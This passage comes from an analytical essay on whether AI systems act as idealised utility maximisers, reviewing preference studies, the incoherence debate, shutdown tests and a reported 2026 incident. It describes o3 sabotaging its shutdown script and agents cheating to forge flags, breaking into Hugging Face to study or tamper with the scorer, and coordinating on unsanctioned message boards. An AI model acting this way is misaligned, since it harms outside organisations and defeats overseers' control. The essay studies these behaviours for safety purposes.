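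The boat resembles the sorcerer's broom more than any language model does, although nobody gave the boat an order in words and it had no concept of a race. It could only steer, so the experiment could not show whether a more capable agent would tamper with its score or protect itself.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

A language model has no running score to raise during a conversation, so researchers have to find out whether its choices fit a utility function before asking whether it maximises one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each prompt described two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked the model to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. The researchers usually repeated each prompt ten times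 and also swapped the order of the outcomes.

They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. The method allows for noise, so a good fit does not require perfect consistency.

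The fit improved with scale, and larger models had firmer preferences and fewer circular ones. In the largest models, less than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of the sets, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular.

Larger models also came closer to following expected utility when they compared gambles. Mazeika and colleagues tested instrumental goals with small scenarios in which a starting state leads to a good or a bad ending. If the good ending has a utility of 1 and the bad ending 0, an idealised agent will value a state with a 70% chance of the good ending at 0.7 and a state with a 20% chance at 0.2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better. On open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

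These results support the claim that capable systems will choose roughly as if they maximised expected utility, at least when answering a questionnaire. They also fit Grace's expectation that systems will become more consistent, though they don't show what causes the change.

On one measure, however, larger models were less like an idealised agent. The researchers offered $1,000 now or a different sum later, and found that larger models discounted the future more hyperbolically, as people do. Suppose a model divides the value of money by 1 + n, where n is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 today to $1,500 in a month, because it values the later sum at only $750. But it prefers $1,500 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because it values them at about $107 and $77. If it applies the same rule a year later, its preference will reverse and it will take the $1,000. An idealised agent with a fixed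 utility function never needs to guard against its later self in this way.

The evidence on power and self-preservation is mixed. Larger models more strongly disliked futures in which their own preferences had reversed, as Omohundro's argument about goal preservation would suggest, though Mazeika and colleagues did not claim that present models actively resist such changes. Models of all sizes had utilities that correlated moderately with gaining non-coercive power, but larger models generally disliked coercive power more. This difference would not be expected if all capable agents valued power as such.

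### Indifference, or no preference at all

When asked to choose between two outcomes, some models answer "A" whichever outcome is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models do this to express indifference when they have to choose. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging the answers across both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 preference, also made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models.

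This is good evidence that the habit hides some information about value. But an agent with a preferential gap between cars and money might give the same answers. A test to distinguish a gap from indifference would raise the $3,000 slightly, to $3,050 for instance, and check whether GPT-4o then chose the money. The jump to $10,000 is too large to distinguish them. The difference matters because Thornley's proposal for the shutdown problem depends on gaps, and because a single utility function can't represent incomplete preferences.

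The results might also depend on how the questions were worded. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues translated their prompts into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and buried the questions in software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these variations. However, the models still had to pick one of two outcomes, and the researchers had used such forced choices to calculate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

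In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o compared lives from the same countries on a five-point scale and chose the middle option, "no preference", every time. On a four-point scale without that option, it again favoured some countries. The paper also reports that superficial changes to a survey, such as reversing the order of the answers, often moved models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

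Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny valuing nationalities differently when asked outright. Both results would make sense if training had taught the model to say that all lives are equal, and it fell back on weaker associations when it could not say so. The ten-to-one figure would then describe those associations. They would still be worrying if they affected what the model does, which a questionnaire can't show.

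### Choices with consequences

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Each model picked one question from each of 900 pairs and answered it. It also chose between pairs of professional tasks and started work on its choice, without being told that the researchers would stop it after a short time.

More capable models again had fewer cycles. On the questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67. When Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favoured one position on the page, it was still −0.60, although the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On the professional tasks, the correlation without those models was −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all models because they count inconsistencies regardless of cause. Mazeika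 and colleagues would count much of the same behaviour as indifference, so part of the reported trend depends on whether one interprets a habit of answering "A" as inconsistency or indifference.

The content of the preferences was unexpected. When models could choose between a short and a long version of a task, they tended to pick the short version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. The models also preferred abstract questions like the ones they wrote about when left to themselves, and avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues could not trace many of these preferences to any training objective, though they had no untrained versions of the models for comparison. Defenders of the idealised agent can fairly say that they expected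 training to produce goals nobody asked for. But their argument gave no reason to expect these particular preferences, and a reluctance to do tedious work is very different from an open-ended goal.

An idealised agent should also work harder for an outcome it values more. Suppose extra effort raises its chance of winning a competition by 0.1, but the effort itself lowers its utility by 0.5. The effort is worthwhile if winning brings an outcome worth 10, since the expected gain is 1, but not if the outcome is worth only 1, since the expected gain is then 0.1. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models behave this way. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices, and these utilities predicted further choices with an average accuracy of 94%. They then asked the model to write essays, grant abstracts, accident reports and translations,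 and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work was judged the best. Other models compared the results without knowing which outcome was on offer.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class writer", or "a skilled writer" (or the equivalent for the task) | 61.2% |
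| A harmful cause, or no named cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is no different from chance. The appeal to try harder helped, so the models were not already doing their best. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but they reacted to harmful causes, so they were not simply ignoring what the sponsor would fund. The most natural reading is that a utility function can describe a model's answers to a questionnaire without guiding the rest of its work. Meacham and Weisberg illustrated this possibility with the cash machine.

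Models also struggle to apply a single utility function on another person's behalf. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of what a user wants and asked for judgements in dollars. Suppose a model says the user would pay at most $300 for one flight and $400 for another. If both cost $250, the price of the second should have to rise by $100 before the user is indifferent between them. When Ford and colleagues asked for that amount directly, the models' answers persistently differed by large sums from the amounts calculated this way. The results show that the method of questioning can change the utility function one infers. They don't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent, because the models were estimating a person's preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)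 recommends treating tests of this kind as diagnostics of a particular trained system, because the results vary with the prompt, the version and the subject.

### Systematic and random mistakes

A model can have consistent preferences and still act erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether more capable systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal. They divided a model's errors into two parts:

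error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ when it repeats the same task. They measured the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The ICLR abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called error-incoherence "incoherence". If the cargo-routing program always delivers three hours late, its bias² is 9, its variance is 0 and its error-incoherence is 0. If it is three hours early half the time and three hours late the other half, its bias is 0, its variance is 9 and its error-incoherence is 1.

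Hägele and colleagues usually took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that made the models reason longer or take more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, which might explain the result, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still much more incoherent, though about equally accurate. This comparison controls for differences between questions, but a model's reasoning might also run longer because it is already confused.

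The effect of model size varied. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer mistakes of both kinds. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

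A better system can score worse on this measure. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 3 to 1, total error falls from 12 to 2, but error-incoherence rises from 0.25 to 0.5. RobertM makes a similar objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. By this definition, he notes, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly incoherent, while a rock is perfectly coherent. He does not see why the model's high score should reassure anyone that it won't pursue goals against his interests. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the Hot Mess study, replied that we would be much better off with such a model. He also expects measured trends in errors to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

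Sohl-Dickstein is right that a very small error is good news if the test covers everything that matters. RobertM's other complaint, that the study leaves out deceptive systems, is harder to answer. Suppose an agent steals whenever nobody is watching, and nobody is watching in 3 of 30 otherwise identical runs. If a theft counts as 1 and honest work as 0, the agent's average is 0.1, so its bias² is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09. Its error-incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, is therefore 0.9, even though it followed the same policy in every run.

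Other critics dispute the explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle which conclusion to draw. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* questioned how agents could be growing less coherent while companies compete to have them complete longer and longer tasks. The two trends are compatible, since a system can fail less often while its remaining failures become more random.

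The experiments are evidence against assuming that a capable system's mistakes will all push in one direction. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause something more like industrial accidents. One remedy is to average several attempts. With a bias² of 1 and a variance of 4, averaging four independent attempts lowers the variance to 1 and error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. But an agent that has deleted a file or sent a payment can't average that action with three others. Averaging also doesn't reduce bias, which Hägele and colleagues worry would dominate if developers trained very capable systems on the wrong objective.

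### Switching models off in the middle of a job

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models would prevent their own shutdown to finish a task. As Thorstad describes the test, a model answered a series of questions and learned partway through that asking for the next question would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

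In one early set of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script 79 times. When the instructions also told o3 to allow itself to be shut down, it sabotaged the script in 7 runs out of 100. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the experiment and blamed the instructions, which told the model to complete its tasks but not what to do if a shutdown got in the way. When the two researchers changed the instructions to state clearly that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

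The drop from 79 to 7 is evidence against the simplest idealised agent. If o3 had cared only about answering every question, permission to shut it down would have made no difference. A model that uses its instructions to work out what the user wants would behave much more like the robot in the off-switch game, and would resist shutdown when it misjudged which instruction mattered more. Such behaviour could still cause harm, because real users also give unclear instructions. Schlatter and colleagues later reported that some models sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told not to.

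Thorstad thinks most of the results for twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. He accepts that some systems resist in some situations, but doubts this shows they would do so when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. The tests provide little evidence for the further conclusion that future systems would resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe, since the models stood to gain only a few more answers to questions.

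### What OpenAI's agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each agent was supposed to exploit a weakness in a program to obtain a "flag", a piece of text that shows success. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives OpenAI's early account that the agents had wanted to steal the solutions.

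*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a later inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators read about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce flags without solving their tasks. They reasoned that the automatic scorer might reject a flag if it detected that they had cheated. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Some joined to get solutions to particular tasks or access to shared computers.

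On the sorcerer's-apprentice reading, the agents carried out a badly stated order to the letter. Somebody told them to get a flag, and nobody said that they must not attack another company to do it. This explains why they were content to get a flag without solving the task, but not why they then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate to the scorer. An agent that cared only about the literal instruction would have handed in the flag. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But they knew they were cheating, which is hard to reconcile with an innocent misreading. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) had already described models in METR's own tests that knew cheating went against the user's intentions and cheated anyway. If the July agents were like those models, they failed because of their motivation, as the theorists had predicted,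 and not because they misunderstood what was wanted.

The reward maximiser of Ring and Orseau, or of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, is a closer match. Suppose an agent thinks a flag obtained by cheating has a 0.2 chance of passing, and that knowing how the scorer works would raise this to 0.6. The knowledge would then increase its chance of passing by up to 0.4, and an agent that cares only about passing has no reason to forgo it except the risk of getting caught. Breaking into a company to learn how the scorer works therefore becomes an instrumental goal.

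However, Greenblatt reports that the agents were mistaken about the scorer. An agent that knew the truth and wanted only a pass would have submitted its first flag without needing to study the scorer. The model can accommodate this, since an idealised agent can hold false beliefs, but theorists who use it seldom look for harm caused by an agent's mistakes. A safeguard designed for a perfectly informed maximiser would have missed the agents' main reason for the attack.

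Training may also have produced a habit of never giving up, without any stable goal behind it. The main model in the attack was an internal one that the investigators call "highly-persistent", while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. That comparison would be more informative if we knew how many agents ran on each model. Imitation probably mattered too. One agent found a way to attack Hugging Face, and hundreds of others were using it within hours, so the 700 or so agents that took part are not independent confirmations that goals lead to power-seeking. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

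The agents' written reasoning is the best evidence about their motives, but it may not show everything that influenced them. beSpacific (2026) reproduces METR's statement that three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. METR has called for companies to investigate how training and the conditions in which agents work give rise to such motives. Developers could help to separate the explanations by convincing the agents that the scorer accepts any flag. Agents that wanted only to pass should then stop studying the scorer, while agents with a habit of attacking whatever is in reach might carry on.

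Other incidents in 2026 leave the same uncertainty. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. An agent that attacks a real company because it believes the company is part of an exercise has a false belief and may have no unwanted goal, but if it knows the company is real and carries on, the goal is the problem. The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, all in 10 of the runs. A perfect maximiser in a fixed situation would have taken such an action every time or never, unless it was exactly indifferent. Behaviour that appears in about 8% of runs suggests an agent that is erratic or very sensitive to small differences in its circumstances.

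There were also warning signs before the July attack. OpenAI said afterwards that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. This evidence did not prevent the attack, but an agent that hid its intentions until it was sure of success would not have left it.

### Cooperation among agents

The arguments about AIXI, the paperclip maker and the shutdown button concern a single agent. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in separate environments used a shared message board to exchange discoveries and divide up the work. One of them, which had a larger budget than the agent that set up the board, directed a significant part of the research into cheating. Some, which the agents called "sacrificial", ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted.

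An agent that cares only about its own score should rarely sacrifice its chance of passing to help others. Suppose a sacrifice lowers an agent's chance of passing by 0.3 and raises the chances of 50 others by 0.05 each. The group's expected number of passes rises by 50 × 0.05 − 0.3 = 2.2, so a maximiser that values everybody's passes would make the sacrifice, while a selfish one would refuse. Some agents had seen a cheated flag and believed this already made them certain to fail, so they would have had almost nothing to lose by making a sacrifice.

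The sacrifice could also be explained if every agent wanted only its own pass. If 51 copies of an agent could choose a policy before knowing which of them would have to make the sacrifice, each would expect to gain 2.2/51, or about 0.04, by agreeing to it. Soares and Fallenstein had argued in 2014 that copies of a program should cooperate for a similar reason, because they will all act alike, so their mathematics allowed for this kind of cooperation. The records don't show whether the July agents reasoned this way, valued the group's success or simply did what other messages on the board suggested. Each explanation calls for a different safeguard. Changing an agent's own reward might deter the selfish copies but would do little to stop an agent that was willing to fail for the group.
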